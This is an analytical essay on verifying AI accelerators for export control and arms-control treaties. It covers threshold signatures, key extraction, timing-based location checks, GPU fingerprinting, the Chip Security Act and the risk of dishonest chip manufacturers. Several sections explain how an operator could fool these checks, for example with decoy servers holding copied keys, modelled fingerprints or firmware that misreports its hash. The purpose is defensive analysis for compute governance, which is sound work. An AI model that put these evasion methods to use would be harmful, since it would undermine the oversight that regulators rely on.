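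Suppose two such co-signers each have an independent 80% chance of noticing a lie and refusing to sign. If the regulator requires both of their signatures as well as the GPU's, a lie gets through only when both co-signers miss it, which is 4% of the time. The share of reports that are false and accepted falls from 5% to 0.2%. With a 2-of-3 rule, the GPU and either co-signer would be enough, so a lie would get through whenever at least one co-signer missed it. That would happen 36% of the time, and 1.8% of reports would be false and accepted. Requiring every signature is much safer for reports about a suspect's own machine, although one broken meter could then stop an honest operator from attesting.

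The co-signers also have to vouch for the same machine, so each device's report should identify the other devices. Otherwise an operator could add a GPU report from another computer, as TEE.fail demonstrated.

Microsoft's Azure already provides a second signature, which shows that a machine is in its cloud. Google publishes the start-up firmware for its protected virtual machines. According to the Ritual employee, somebody could run that firmware on similar hardware in a basement and get an attestation that looks just like one from Google's data centre, because Google doesn't sign any statement about where the machine is. Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsement would let any hosting company sign a statement like Azure's about a processor's ID number. A factory reset gives the processor a new ID, so endorsements of the old one stop working, as do forged reports that use it.

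As with the ownership checks described earlier, a regulator can't rely on these signatures if the provider is the operator it suspects.

### Secret Network: a copied key

More holders reduce the risk only if each one has a different share. In Secret Network, a blockchain that runs programs on private data, the validators, the computers that process transactions, each kept a copy of the same master key inside an SGX enclave. Ordinary full nodes had a copy too. Blockworks' *Secret Network Crypto Transactions Not So Secret After All* reports that in 2022 researchers recovered the key from a full node, which anyone could run.

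With the figures from the quorum calculation, the difference is large:

| Arrangement | Chance that a thief gets the key |
|---|---|
| One holder | 5% |
| Three holders with a copy each | 14% |
| Three holders with shares, two needed | 0.7% |
| Fifty holders with a copy each | 92% |

The Ritual employee distinguishes between guarantees of correctness and guarantees of secrecy. If many operators run the same calculation, one honest operator can notice a wrong answer, so adding operators makes the result more trustworthy. But if they all hold the same secret, each one is another place to steal it from, which is why every new validator made the master key easier to steal.

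sgx.fail's *How Stuff Gets eXposed* explains that the key would also have revealed every private transaction since the chain began. A stolen signing key is less serious in this respect because it doesn't reveal old secrets, but it does cast doubt on old reports unless someone else recorded when they arrived.

Secret Network has since made it possible to replace the master key. According to its *Consensus seed rotation*, every node receives the new key and keeps the original to read older data. Replacing the key shuts out a thief who has lost access to the network, but it doesn't reduce the number of copies.

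Researchers obtained the master key again in the memory attacks of 2025, and the network then stopped letting just anyone add a node. According to Secret Network (2026), new validators now need approval by a vote, except for machines in Microsoft's cloud. The network is also considering a scheme in which each node would store only part of the master key, but concedes that this would not fully protect against the physical attacks. Presumably a node would still have to assemble the key in memory at some point, and an interposer could read it there.

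In a network like this, splitting a signing key is more practical than splitting an encryption key. If an encryption key were properly split, the nodes would have to work together every time they read private data. An accelerator might sign a report only once an hour, and FROST needs only a few short messages for each signature.

### Lost shares, delay and renewal

With a 2-of-3 rule, the group can still sign if a hardware failure destroys one share, and the two remaining holders can rebuild the lost share. In the example, holder 2's share lies halfway between the others on the line, so it is (8 + 14) / 2 = 11. In practice, they would use a protocol that gives the result to a replacement device without showing anyone the other shares. If two shares are lost, nobody can sign with that key again.

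The threshold also affects reliability. If each holder is independently offline 1% of the time, a 2-of-3 group is unable to sign about 0.03% of the time, compared with about 3% for a group that needs all three.

A FROST session fails if a chosen signer drops out or sends a wrong partial signature, and the coordinator then has to start again. The coordinator can identify a signer who sent a wrong value, but FROST has no way to identify one who doesn't answer. An operator trying to obstruct an inspection would naturally stay silent, because a missing reply is much easier to blame on a network fault than a bad signature is. ROAST, a protocol that runs on top of FROST, keeps signing possible despite such failures.

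The delay should be tolerable. If a round trip to the most distant signer takes 100 milliseconds, two rounds take about 200. Holders can save a round by sending their commitments before the message to be signed exists, but they then have to store the one-time numbers safely and never use them twice. This could be a problem if an attacker can roll back a co-signer's memory. DDRop made processors read old data as if it were new, and a co-signer misled this way could reuse a one-time number and give away its share of the key.

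A threshold signer outside an air-gapped data centre can't take part in the signing exchange. With a multi-signature, the devices could sign on the day and an inspector could add a signature at the next visit.

A patient thief might also steal shares one at a time, taking one this year and another in three years. Share renewal protects against this by giving every holder a new share of the same secret. The holders jointly create a random line that passes through zero, such as 6z, and add it to the old one:

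| | Holder 1 | Holder 2 | Holder 3 | Secret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old line, 5 + 3z | 8 | 11 | 14 | 5 |
| New line, 5 + 9z | 14 | 6 | 15 | 5 |

A thief with holder 1's old share and holder 3's new one would calculate 10 × 8 + 8 × 15 = 200 = 13 mod 17, which is not the private key. The private key hasn't changed, so the public key and its certificates remain valid and verifiers don't have to do anything. On Secret Network, by contrast, changing the master key also means changing the keys for the data.

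Renewing the shares greatly reduces the risk of key theft over an accelerator's working life. If the thief has a 5% chance per year of getting each share, then after ten years without renewal the chance of having at least two is about 35%. With yearly renewal it is about 7%, assuming each renewal also locks the thief out of any holder they had broken into. NIST's call (Brandão and Peralta) requires every submitting team to discuss how its scheme would recover from attackers who move from one holder to the next.

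Renewing the shares only works if the holders delete their old ones, and an outsider can't confirm that they have. A chip that holds a share also couldn't keep it in fuses, because it can't rewrite them. It would have to keep the share in rewritable memory, encrypted with a key from the fuses, and it would need protection against an operator who restored an old copy.

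## Checking a chip without relying on its key: location tests and GPU fingerprints

Co-signers can make reports harder to forge, but an export-control regulator first wants to know whether an accelerator is still where the buyer said it would be. A server can test this remotely by timing the accelerator's replies, because no signal travels faster than light. However, the usual form of this test depends on the same signing key as the accelerator's reports.

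### Timing a signed reply

*Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, judged timing to be the most promising way to check where exported chips are. The verifier uses landmarks, which are trusted servers in known places. One check runs like this:

1. The landmark sends the chip a nonce and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the nonce with its attestation key and sends back the signature.
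3. The landmark stops the clock and checks the signature and certificates.
4. If the round trip took t milliseconds, the chip is at most d = 300 × t / 2 kilometres away, because light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond.

The operator can make a chip seem further away by delaying its reply, but can't make it seem nearer. The test can therefore show that a chip is outside a forbidden country, but not that it is inside one. A slow reply might only be due to a busy network, so a sensible verifier would repeat the test and use the fastest reply.

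GPS is more precise, but its signals are too weak to get through data centre walls and are easy to fake, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*.

Suppose the nearest forbidden territory is 1,500 kilometres from the landmark. Light needs 10 milliseconds to get there and back, so a valid reply in less time rules that territory out. A chip in a permitted location must also reply within 10 milliseconds, but its signals travel through optical fibre, where they cover only about 200 kilometres per millisecond, according to the LessWrong post *AI compute governance verifying AI chip location*. If the chip takes 4 milliseconds to sign, 6 are left for the journey, enough for 600 kilometres of fibre each way. Cables rarely run straight, so the landmark has to be less than 600 kilometres from the chip.

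A worldwide system would therefore need many landmarks. Transformer reports an IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 new servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. A demonstration with H100s instead used ordinary Google cloud servers, which might cost less. The GPUs already have keys and can sign, so IAPS researchers thought the necessary firmware update might cost less than $1 million.

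### A decoy with a copied key

Timing stops relay attacks, which better key storage can't prevent. In these attacks, the operator moves the chip and leaves a computer behind to forward the landmark's messages. If the chip is now 3,000 kilometres away, forwarding adds at least 20 milliseconds, so the reply arrives too late.

An operator with a copy of the key can have the decoy sign the nonce on the spot instead of forwarding it to the chip. The landmark correctly calculates that the signer is nearby, but the test measures the distance to the nearest copy of the key, which may not be the one in the chip.

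O'Gara and colleagues describe a version of this fraud in which the decoy is another chip. But signing a nonce takes very little computing power, so one cheap server with the copied keys of a thousand GPUs could sign for all of them, and the operator wouldn't have to leave any accelerators behind.

For a large smuggling ring, that could be worthwhile. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites a Bloomberg report that more than 8,000 AI chips, worth $300 million or about $37,500 each, reached Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company. If an extraction attack cost $1 million to develop and $500 to repeat, as in the earlier example, copying 8,000 keys would cost $625 per chip, less than 2% of the price.

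### How many landmarks can lie

An operator could also bribe or hack a landmark so that it reports a false time. Using several landmarks near the data centre can protect against this. If at most f of them are dishonest, and the verifier clears a chip only when the times from at least f + 1 landmarks rule out the forbidden territory, then at least one of those landmarks is honest.

Dishonest landmarks could also report slow times to get an honest operator into trouble. To clear its chip anyway, the operator needs f + 1 honest landmarks in range, which makes 2f + 1 in total. With five landmarks, the verifier can tolerate two dishonest ones:

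| Real situation | Three honest landmarks | Two dishonest landmarks | Result when three must agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip has moved, key is safe | 25 ms: too slow | 5 ms: cleared | Not cleared |
| Chip is in place | 5 ms: cleared | 40 ms: too slow | Cleared |
| Chip has moved, decoy has its key | 5 ms: cleared | 5 ms: cleared | Cleared |

In the last row, the honest landmarks have measured everything correctly, and using fifty of them would give the same answer. Another paper called *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an unsigned design that draws on interviews with seven academics, claims to withstand the compromise of a limited number of landmarks. That protects the timing measurements, but every landmark still relies on the chip's key, which is a single point of failure.

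The landmarks also have to be independent of each other, like the key holders in a quorum. Five servers rented from one cloud company are not independent, because they have the same administrators. And because landmarks must be within a few hundred kilometres of the data centre, many would be in the operator's own country, where the government might be able to pressure whoever runs them.

### A race inside the GPU

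A landmark could defeat the decoy by requesting something that only one particular GPU can produce. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel (2026) propose using a hardware fingerprint in place of the key. Like a PUF, the fingerprint comes from chance manufacturing differences, but ordinary software can measure it, so the GPU needs no new circuits.

A GPU contains many small processors called streaming multiprocessors, which run programs in parallel and share memory. Tee and Happel make them race each other, refining a method that Hohentanner and colleagues published in 2025:

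1. The program warms up the GPU.
2. In each round, a random number generator picks one thread (a single strand of the program) on each multiprocessor and decides how long it must wait.
3. After waiting, each chosen thread reads a shared counter and adds 1 to it. Only one thread can do this at a time, so the number it reads depends on when it got there.
4. Every few rounds, the program makes the multiprocessors wait for each other, which disturbs the results further.
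5. At the end, the program joins the numbers from all the multiprocessors into one long fingerprint.

Suppose a single round has three multiprocessors, A, B and C. On one GPU, A reaches the counter first, then C, then B, so A, B and C read 0, 2 and 1. On a second GPU, C is slightly quicker and arrives before A, so they read 1, 2 and 0. To compare two fingerprints, Tee and Happel add up the differences between matching numbers, which here gives 1 + 0 + 1 = 2. Two runs on the same GPU also differ a little, but usually much less than runs on different GPUs.

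If each GPU had only one fingerprint, the operator could record it during the first check and replay it from a decoy in later ones. The program therefore takes a seed, a number that initializes the generator in step 2. Changing the seed changes the threads, the waits and the fingerprint.

Before a GPU is sold, someone runs the program on it with many random seeds and records the results, a step Tee and Happel call registration. In each later check, the landmark sends one of those seeds that it hasn't used before, times the reply and compares the fingerprint with the record.

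There must be too many possible seeds for the operator to try them all in advance. If a seed were a 32-bit number, recording all 4.3 billion fingerprints at the program's present speed would take one GPU nearly 400 years.

### Twenty-four GPUs

Tee and Happel tested the program on 24 NVIDIA H200 GPUs rented through the cloud marketplace vast.ai. They ran each of two seeds ten times on each GPU, for 480 runs in total, each lasting about 2.9 seconds. For each GPU and seed, they treated eight runs as the registered record and the other two as later checks. They then matched each check to the closest registered fingerprint, and repeated this for the different ways of dividing up the runs.

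| Check | Correct GPU identified | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| One run | 98.8% | 97.3% to 99.5% |
| Better match of two runs | 100% | 98.5% to 100% |

Random guessing would have been right about 4% of the time. In a separate test with 8 GPUs and 16 seeds, changing the seed clearly changed the fingerprint. Tee and Happel compared the fingerprints directly, without machine learning, so better analysis might get more out of the same data.

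This is a good result for a first attempt, but 24 GPUs is a very small sample. The lower end of the interval for paired runs, 98.5%, would mean 150 mistakes each time a regulator checked 10,000 GPUs. A larger group is also more likely to contain lookalikes, because 24 GPUs form 276 possible pairs and 10,000 form almost 50 million. Tee and Happel expect a larger system to need more runs at both registration and checking.

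A regulator's task would be easier than the experiment in one way, because the regulator knows which GPU is supposed to answer. It only has to decide whether the reply is close enough to that GPU's record. Fingerprints from the same GPU occasionally varied a lot, so a strict limit would fail some genuine chips. A loose limit could let an operator answer with whichever of its other GPUs most resembled the one it wanted to hide, although the substitute would have to match on many seeds.

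Nobody has yet shown that the fingerprints last. A GPU might be shipped overseas and first checked in a hot data centre months after leaving the factory. Tee and Happel list transport, power cycles, temperature and age as things to test. They suggest correcting for any drift in the fingerprint or registering each GPU under several conditions. A driver update might conceivably alter the race too.

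### The 2.9 seconds

The program's long running time is a serious problem for a test based on the speed of light. In 2.9 seconds, a signal could travel to a point 435,000 kilometres away and back, which is further than the Moon. The landmark therefore has to subtract the program's expected running time and estimate the distance from the remainder. If the operator can run the program faster than expected, the chip can be further away than this estimate.

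Doing a 2.9-second task 1% faster frees 29 milliseconds. At 200 kilometres per millisecond, a signal covers 5,800 kilometres of fibre in that time, so the operator could move the GPU about 2,900 kilometres further away without replying any later:

| Speed-up | Time freed | Extra distance in fibre, each way |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.9 ms | 290 km |
| 1% | 29 ms | 2,900 km |
| 5% | 145 ms | 14,500 km |
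| 7% | 203 ms | 20,300 km |

The last distance is about half the Earth's circumference, enough to reach anywhere on Earth. Tee and Happel warn that an operator might rewrite the program to run faster or run the GPU above its normal speed (overclocking). Ordinary variation in running time causes the same difficulty, because the landmark must allow for an honest GPU's slowest runs. To limit the error to 100 kilometres of fibre, the landmark would have to predict the running time to within 1 millisecond in 2,900.

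One possible remedy is to divide the measurement into 100 short challenges and send each new seed only after the previous reply. A 1% speed-up would then free 0.29 milliseconds per challenge, equivalent to 29 kilometres of distance. But the published accuracy figures come from full-length runs, and shorter runs would probably be noisier.

The landmark also can't measure distance with a quick signed reply and check identity separately with a slow fingerprint, because the decoy would sign the reply with the copied key and the GPU that had moved would supply the fingerprint from wherever it was. But even a fingerprint test too slow to measure distance would make smuggling more awkward, because the smuggled GPU would have to stay online and interrupt its work for every challenge.

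### Imitating a GPU

An operator wouldn't need the GPU if a computer could predict its fingerprints. Attackers have predicted the outputs of arbiter PUFs, and the GPU race may have the same weakness if its outcome depends largely on fixed delays between the multiprocessors and the counter. An operator could collect about 200,000 fingerprints a week from one GPU and fit a model to them. The model could make some errors, since the regulator must accept some noise.

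Tee and Happel don't claim to have ruled this out. They developed the program by trial and error because NVIDIA keeps the inner workings of its GPUs secret. They say that showing the program is secure would probably take several rounds of attack and redesign. NVIDIA's engineers could judge much better how hard the race is to simulate.

They also suggest developing many different fingerprinting programs, so that an operator who had beaten all the known ones might still face an unknown one in the next challenge. This helps, but the supply is limited because the regulator can use a program only if somebody ran it on that GPU at registration.

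### Who keeps the fingerprints

Fingerprints remove the need to protect a key inside the GPU, but the verifier must keep its register of fingerprints secret. The register contains the correct answers, so anyone who steals it can answer future challenges for every GPU on the list, from anywhere and without access to the chips. Signatures avoid this problem because the verifier needs only public information to check them, which is of no use to a thief.

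Even a list of the seeds would let an operator who still had the GPUs fake the checks. If the regulator checked each GPU daily for five years, it would use 1,825 seeds. An operator who learned those seeds could record a GPU's fingerprint for each one in about an hour and a half, then move the GPU and answer the checks from the recordings. The regulator couldn't protect the register by hashing it, as websites do with passwords, because two runs are never quite the same and their hashes wouldn't match.

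Registration would take longer than this theft. With eight runs per seed, as in the experiment, registering 1,825 seeds would occupy each GPU for almost 12 hours. Registering only enough seeds for weekly checks would take less than two hours. The manufacturer could run the program on many GPUs at once during factory testing, but it would then know all the answers, and a government that distrusted the manufacturer would want to do its own registration. If several governments shared one register, each copy would be another place to steal it from. They could avoid this by registering separate sets of seeds, though this would take more factory time.

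GPUs that customers already have would need to be registered on site, with an inspector present to make sure the operator ran the program on the right chips.

### The Chip Security Act

Location checks for AI chips were close to becoming law in the United States by December 2026. The Chip Security Act would require them for advanced chips sold abroad. Reuters (2025) reported that a bipartisan group of eight lawmakers introduced the bill in the House in May 2025, and Senator Tom Cotton introduced a Senate version the same month.

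Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 and compares its deadlines with the original ones:

| Provision | Deadline in May 2025 | Deadline in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The Commerce Department requires a "chip security mechanism" for exported chips | 180 days after enactment | One year after enactment |
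| It makes a rule on reporting possible diversion and tampering | 180 days | One year |
| It assesses stronger mechanisms | One year | Two years |
| It requires stronger mechanisms | Compulsory if appropriate | Optional, up to two years after the assessment |

The mechanism can be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, and "periodic on-site audits" count. Rehman objects that the audits don't have to be random or at short notice, so an operator could prepare for them. An operator with enough warning could bring smuggled GPUs back for the audit.

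Rehman expected Congress to pass the measure as part of the annual defence bill. On 3 December, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee signalled support for a group of chip bills that committee members wanted in the defence package (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). Five days later, a senior House Republican released the defence bill's text. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reports that the text includes new requirements for businesses to track their chips, and that the House could vote within days.

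### What industry objected to

Chip companies have objected mostly on grounds of cost, feasibility and foreign customers' trust. In July 2025, the Semiconductor Industry Association and other trade groups called the tracking requirements "burdensome" and asked for a feasibility review first. In March 2026, the association, whose members include NVIDIA, called them "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

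Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former particle physicist who co-sponsored the bill, gave a different account to MIT Technology Review in November 2026. He said NVIDIA's representatives had told him in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) adds that the representatives put nothing in writing and that NVIDIA did not respond to requests for comment. Foster's account is second-hand and comes from a supporter of the bill, but it fits the H100 demonstration. Even if NVIDIA can build the check, it may not know whether the check would work against an operator who extracts keys.

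NVIDIA has also said that its chips should have no backdoors or kill switches. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill, replies that the bill cannot be read as requiring a kill switch or a geofence, which would disable a chip outside an approved area. A chip can send a signed reply to a timing challenge without having a kill switch or a geofence.

Tech Policy Press' *Why tracking the location of AI chips is a mirage* makes a more fundamental criticism, that a GPU in Singapore could be serving an American company or an intermediary with ties to China. Better timing measurements can't show who is using a chip. The defence bill deals with this separately by directing the Commerce Department to require licences for remote access to AI chips.

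### What counts as secure

*Tracking AI Chips*, a 2026 report by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, gives the most detailed comparison of methods. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), an interview with Feldgoise, cites one estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Feldgoise cautions that such estimates are very uncertain.

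The CSET researchers assessed in-person, postal and video inspections; inventory software; and location methods based on GPS, network connections or timing. They asked whether each method was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and timing met all four criteria at the time. The team then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than timing did. Feldgoise still said timing had serious limitations and recommended inspections as a supplement, especially for following up suspicious results.

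Location checks based on timing pass CSET's security test on today's chips, even though the chips' makers don't promise that keys will survive a sophisticated physical attack. CSET therefore presumably uses "secure" to mean something less than resistance to key extraction. That standard is defensible for export enforcement, because officials mainly need leads to investigate and many smugglers have no chip laboratory. Forcing smugglers to find a laboratory, or to explain why 8,000 GPUs have stopped responding, is better than having no check. The standard would be too weak for a treaty with a state that has such laboratories.

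The provisions Rehman quotes don't require resistance to key extraction either. They require a mechanism that allows "reliable verification" as far as practicable, using techniques that are feasible when the law takes effect. The reporting rule covers efforts to "spoof" or "falsify" a mechanism, but it applies when the mechanism fails to confirm that a chip is in a permitted place, and a decoy with a copied key would pass that check every time. There would be nothing to report unless somebody found other evidence of tampering.

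The Commerce Department could set a standard for key protection through its assessment of stronger mechanisms. If Congress enacted the March version in December 2026, the department would have until December 2028 to finish that assessment and until December 2030 to require anything new. Any such requirement would apply when a chip is exported, so accelerators already abroad could keep using keys that were never designed to resist extraction by the chips' owners.

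## Keys among parties that do not trust the manufacturer or each other

Every method so far requires some trust in the chip's manufacturer. NVIDIA's customers trust it to destroy its copies of device keys, to certify only chips it has made, and to sign only honest firmware. An American export-control office can probably accept that. Under a treaty between the United States and China, however, Chinese inspectors would check American data centres full of American chips, and they would have to assume that the manufacturer might help its government cheat. American inspectors would have the same worry about Huawei's chips in China.

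A dishonest manufacturer can keep a copy of each device identity key, so it doesn't need a laboratory to extract keys. It can also certify keys for accelerators that don't exist. Flashbots' *ZTEE*, an essay from a blockchain research organisation, calls copied keys and phony certificates the most obvious holes in today's attestation systems. It also says that as many as ten parties may handle a chip during packaging and testing.

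### Where the key comes from

In key injection, the factory generates a key on an outside computer and writes it into the chip. The factory can easily keep a copy, and an inspector could not detect this even by taking the chip apart, because copying the key leaves no mark on the chip. Flashbots rejects injection for this reason. The H100 apparently gets its key by injection.

A chip can instead generate its own key, from a random number generator or a PUF, so that the factory sees only the public key. With a random number generator, the chip can also wait until after inspection to create its key, so earlier handlers have no key to steal. Under a treaty, an inspector would have to start key generation, because the operator is not trusted either.

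The designer could still cheat. Flashbots suggests sampling the generator's output to check that it looks random, but a dishonest designer could build a chip that calculates its private key d as

d = H(S, serial number)

where S is a secret that only the designer knows. The keys would pass every statistical test, and the designer could recalculate any of them from a serial number. There is a suspected precedent. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a companion to the flexHEG reports, mentions speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened Dual_EC_DRBG, a standard method of generating random numbers.

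An inspector can defeat this trick by contributing to the key. With the small numbers used earlier for threshold signatures, suppose the chip picks 9 and publishes 9G. The inspector picks 13 and gives it to the chip privately. The chip adds the two to get its private key, 22 ≡ 5 (mod 17), and the inspector checks that the public key equals 9G + 13G. A designer who predicted the 9 doesn't know the 13, and the inspector doesn't know the 9. The chip has to publish 9G first, or it could choose a number that cancels out the inspector's. Several states could each add a number. A hidden circuit could still leak the finished key, so inspectors would have to examine the chip's design as well.

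### Witnesses and a divided root key

The manufacturer's signing key needs protection too. Certificate authorities, which sign certificates for others, usually create their most important keys in a key ceremony. Staff follow a written script to generate the key on an offline machine while auditors watch and cameras record. For a treaty, rival states could send witnesses, who could confirm that nobody openly copied the key but couldn't see what the machine did internally. The key would also stay in use for years after the witnesses left.

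A quorum gives the witnesses lasting control, because the manufacturer can't sign without them. *A Full Threshold NIST PQC-Compliant Framework for Distributed Trust* (Sedghighadikolaei, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system, SHIELD, designed for the certificate authorities of the US federal government. SHIELD splits an ML-DSA key among several servers, all of which must take part in every signature. It follows the standard signing procedure exactly, whereas other threshold versions of ML-DSA alter the procedure, so federal agencies would have to validate them again.

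The designers had a single owner in mind, though. One trusted authority generates the whole key, hands out the shares and then deletes the original. A rival state couldn't confirm the deletion, so it would probably insist on distributed key generation. Any one server can also stop all signing by refusing to take part.

SHIELD is probably fast enough for a chip factory. A successful signing attempt among four servers takes under half a second, not counting work done in advance. ML-DSA discards some attempts, so a signature needs about four attempts on average at the lowest security level. At two seconds per certificate, one group of servers could certify about 43,000 chips a day, or 4 million in about three months.

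But each member needs its own count of the chips that leave the production line, or the quorum will certify invented chips too. The quorum also can't protect against copied device keys, because those keys belong to a real chip with a correct certificate.

### When the designer is the suspect

In the RAND working paper *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) consider an extreme case in which chip designers, manufacturers, cloud providers and users may all be working together against the verifier.

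In that case, the designer's firmware-signing key may be more useful for cheating than any device key. Secure boot accepts any firmware the designer has signed, so the designer could sign a version that undercounts computation, and the operator could load it without extracting a key. Measurements should reveal the unfamiliar version, but firmware does the measuring, so malicious start-up code could report the hash of the approved version instead.

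Baker and colleagues conclude that the verifier needs a secure way to revoke the designer's signing key, and suggest that the verifier could take over approving firmware. The inspected state would then risk receiving malicious firmware from the verifier. Requiring signatures from both would protect each from the other but delay urgent security fixes. Revocation fails if the designer has hidden a second accepted key in the read-only start-up code, so inspectors would need to read that code from a sampled chip.

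The verifier can't take reference values from an untrusted designer either. Baker and colleagues propose that the two sides produce them together by simulating an honest start-up inside a TEE or something similar.

A designer could also understate a chip's speed. Suppose a chip sold as doing 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second can really do 1.2 × 10<sup>15</sup>. An operator with 10,000 of them would have 2 × 10<sup>18</sup> undeclared operations a second, even if every chip accurately reported how long it had worked. Inspectors could estimate the true speed by comparing the chip with familiar ones, or determine it from images of the circuits.

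### Taking sampled chips apart

To get those images, inspectors strip a chip layer by layer and scan each layer with an electron microscope. A modern chip can have up to 100 layers. Baker and colleagues suggest saving time by stripping many copies at once, each to a different layer, or by scanning only the security circuits. Checking that the scanned layout matches the design the manufacturer disclosed is an open research problem. Even a perfect match wouldn't rule out backdoors in the disclosed design.

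The process destroys the chip, so inspectors can examine only a sample. If they examine a random share p of all chips, and n chips have been altered, the chance of finding at least one altered chip is

1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests examining one chip in a thousand:

| Altered chips | Chance that the sample includes one |
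|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 5,000 | 99.3% |

These figures assume that inspectors recognise every altered chip they examine. Sampling is useful against a factory that alters chips in bulk, but it can't detect copied keys, however many chips are inspected.

The same report proposes giving buyers randomly chosen devices, so that a dishonest buyer can't collect the altered ones. An operator who bought 5% of the output would receive only about 50 of 1,000 altered chips, and might not know which ones they were. Flashbots would also assign chips at random to independent verifiers and include some that should fail, to catch verifiers who don't inspect the chips.

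Images of a destroyed chip are weak evidence in a dispute, because nobody can prove which chip they came from. Flashbots worries that somebody could use such images to frame a manufacturer. Infra-red imaging leaves the chip intact, but it shows only coarse features. It also needs an exposed back surface, so the chip cannot have some of the coverings that protect against tampering.

### Comparing chips from different suppliers

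A verifier can also look for backdoors by running the same computation on devices from several suppliers, as Baker and colleagues suggest. A backdoor that changed the result on one device would cause a mismatch, unless the suppliers had coordinated.

Rechecking a chip's work on other hardware works best for simple calculations. To recheck part of an AI training run on another make of chip, somebody has to convert the code, and the results may match only approximately, so small deliberate changes could go undetected. Simulating the original chip on trusted hardware could cost about 10,000 times as much as using the chip itself.

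*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* applies the idea to the guarantee processor that monitors a flexHEG's accelerator. Two rival blocs would each build one, all data would pass through both, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. Each bloc could then trust the device without trusting its rival's processor. The two processors should have separate signing keys, because a shared key would be only as safe as the weaker processor. The arrangement would also let either bloc sabotage the other's accelerators, locking them by making its own processor give wrong outputs.

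The blocs would still need an enclosure that both trusted. They could put one bloc's enclosure inside the other's, or each could build the enclosures for its rival's accelerators, since it would want those to be hard to open. The report advises against the same swap for guarantee processors, because the builder could hide a flaw that restricted its rival's chips.

### Six layers around a stolen key

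Suppose that all these precautions fail and an operator copies the keys of 10,000 GPUs. If the verifier relies only on signed reports, the operator can hide everything those GPUs do. Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of verification, so that an operator who defeats one still has to get past the rest:

| Layer | What it could reveal despite forged reports | What is still missing |
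|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | Very little | Thoroughly vetted designs, and a way to check what code is running |
| Taps on the network between chips | Traffic that doesn't fit the declared work | Suitable taps, and a method of matching traffic to work |
| Power meters and other sensors, plus repeat runs of declared work | Too much electricity used, or results that nobody can reproduce | Sensors, accurate models of power use, and tests for faked training records |
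| Whistleblowers | The theft or the hidden work | Evidence of how well it would work |
| Staff interviews | Inconsistent stories | Evidence of how well it would work |
| National intelligence agencies | Suspicious messages, purchases or buildings | Evidence of how well it would work |

The layers that use sensors and taps roughly limit how much computation an operator can hide with a stolen key. Suppose a site has 10,000 GPUs, each doing 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, and the verifier can account for the site's computation to within 5%. The operator can hide the work of about 500 GPUs, or 5 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations in 10<sup>7</sup> seconds. Without the outside measurements, it could hide 10<sup>26</sup>. The measurements reduce the hidden total twentyfold, but it is still five times the strict treaty threshold mentioned at the start. Baker and colleagues accept that these methods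 suit agreements that can tolerate a fairly large margin of error.

The six layers are not fully independent. Sensors and taps sit in the operator's building, and if they sign their readings, the operator can try to extract their keys too. These devices should be easier to protect than a GPU, because their designers can put security ahead of speed and the verifier can choose the supplier. The last three layers all depend on how many people know about the cheating. A small, carefully vetted team could steal the keys, but the hidden training run would need more people. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4 and Google listed 1,254 to Gemini, though automation may reduce the number needed.

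Repeat runs require computers that both sides trust. Baker and colleagues suggest a cluster in which the verifier supplies and guards the chips, while the inspected state controls what information leaves the building. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) think a jointly verified data centre, combined with specialised monitoring hardware, could make treaty verification possible within a few years of serious effort. Scher and Thiergart had called mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order" in 2024. Funding so far has been small. Baker and colleagues list $4.1 million in grants for flexHEG research in 2024 and an expected $2 million to $10 million, announced in 2025, for related mechanisms.

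### A chip with no secret to steal

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, avoids the problem of key extraction by leaving private keys off the chip. The design scatters thousands of small "security blocks" through an accelerator. Each one works like this:

1. When the chip powers on, the block has a usage allowance of zero.
2. The block generates a random nonce, which the chip's owner sends to a licensor.
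3. The licensor signs the nonce with its private key and returns the signature as a licence.
4. The block checks the signature against a public key built into its circuit, then increases its allowance.
5. Each operation the block handles reduces the allowance by one. At zero, the block stops doing a small job that the chip depends on, such as routing data.

A block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take up roughly 0.5% of a chip the size of an H100. An attacker would have to disable most of them without damaging the surrounding circuits.

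Imaging the chip or measuring its emissions, as in EUCLEAK, would reveal only a public key. But an attacker who replaced that key with their own could sign licences for the chip. Petrie therefore has the factory build the key permanently into the circuit instead of writing it into antifuses afterwards. The nonces also need protection, because an operator who could make a block repeat a nonce could reuse an old licence.

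A chip with no secret also can't prove its identity. The licensor receives a nonce and has to trust the owner about which chip produced it. An operator could request a licence for a declared accelerator and use it on a smuggled one, leaving the declared accelerator idle. Licences therefore limit how many chips can run, but they don't show where the chips are or what they are doing. Petrie suggests that later versions of the blocks could sign records of the work they allow, but those versions would need private keys.

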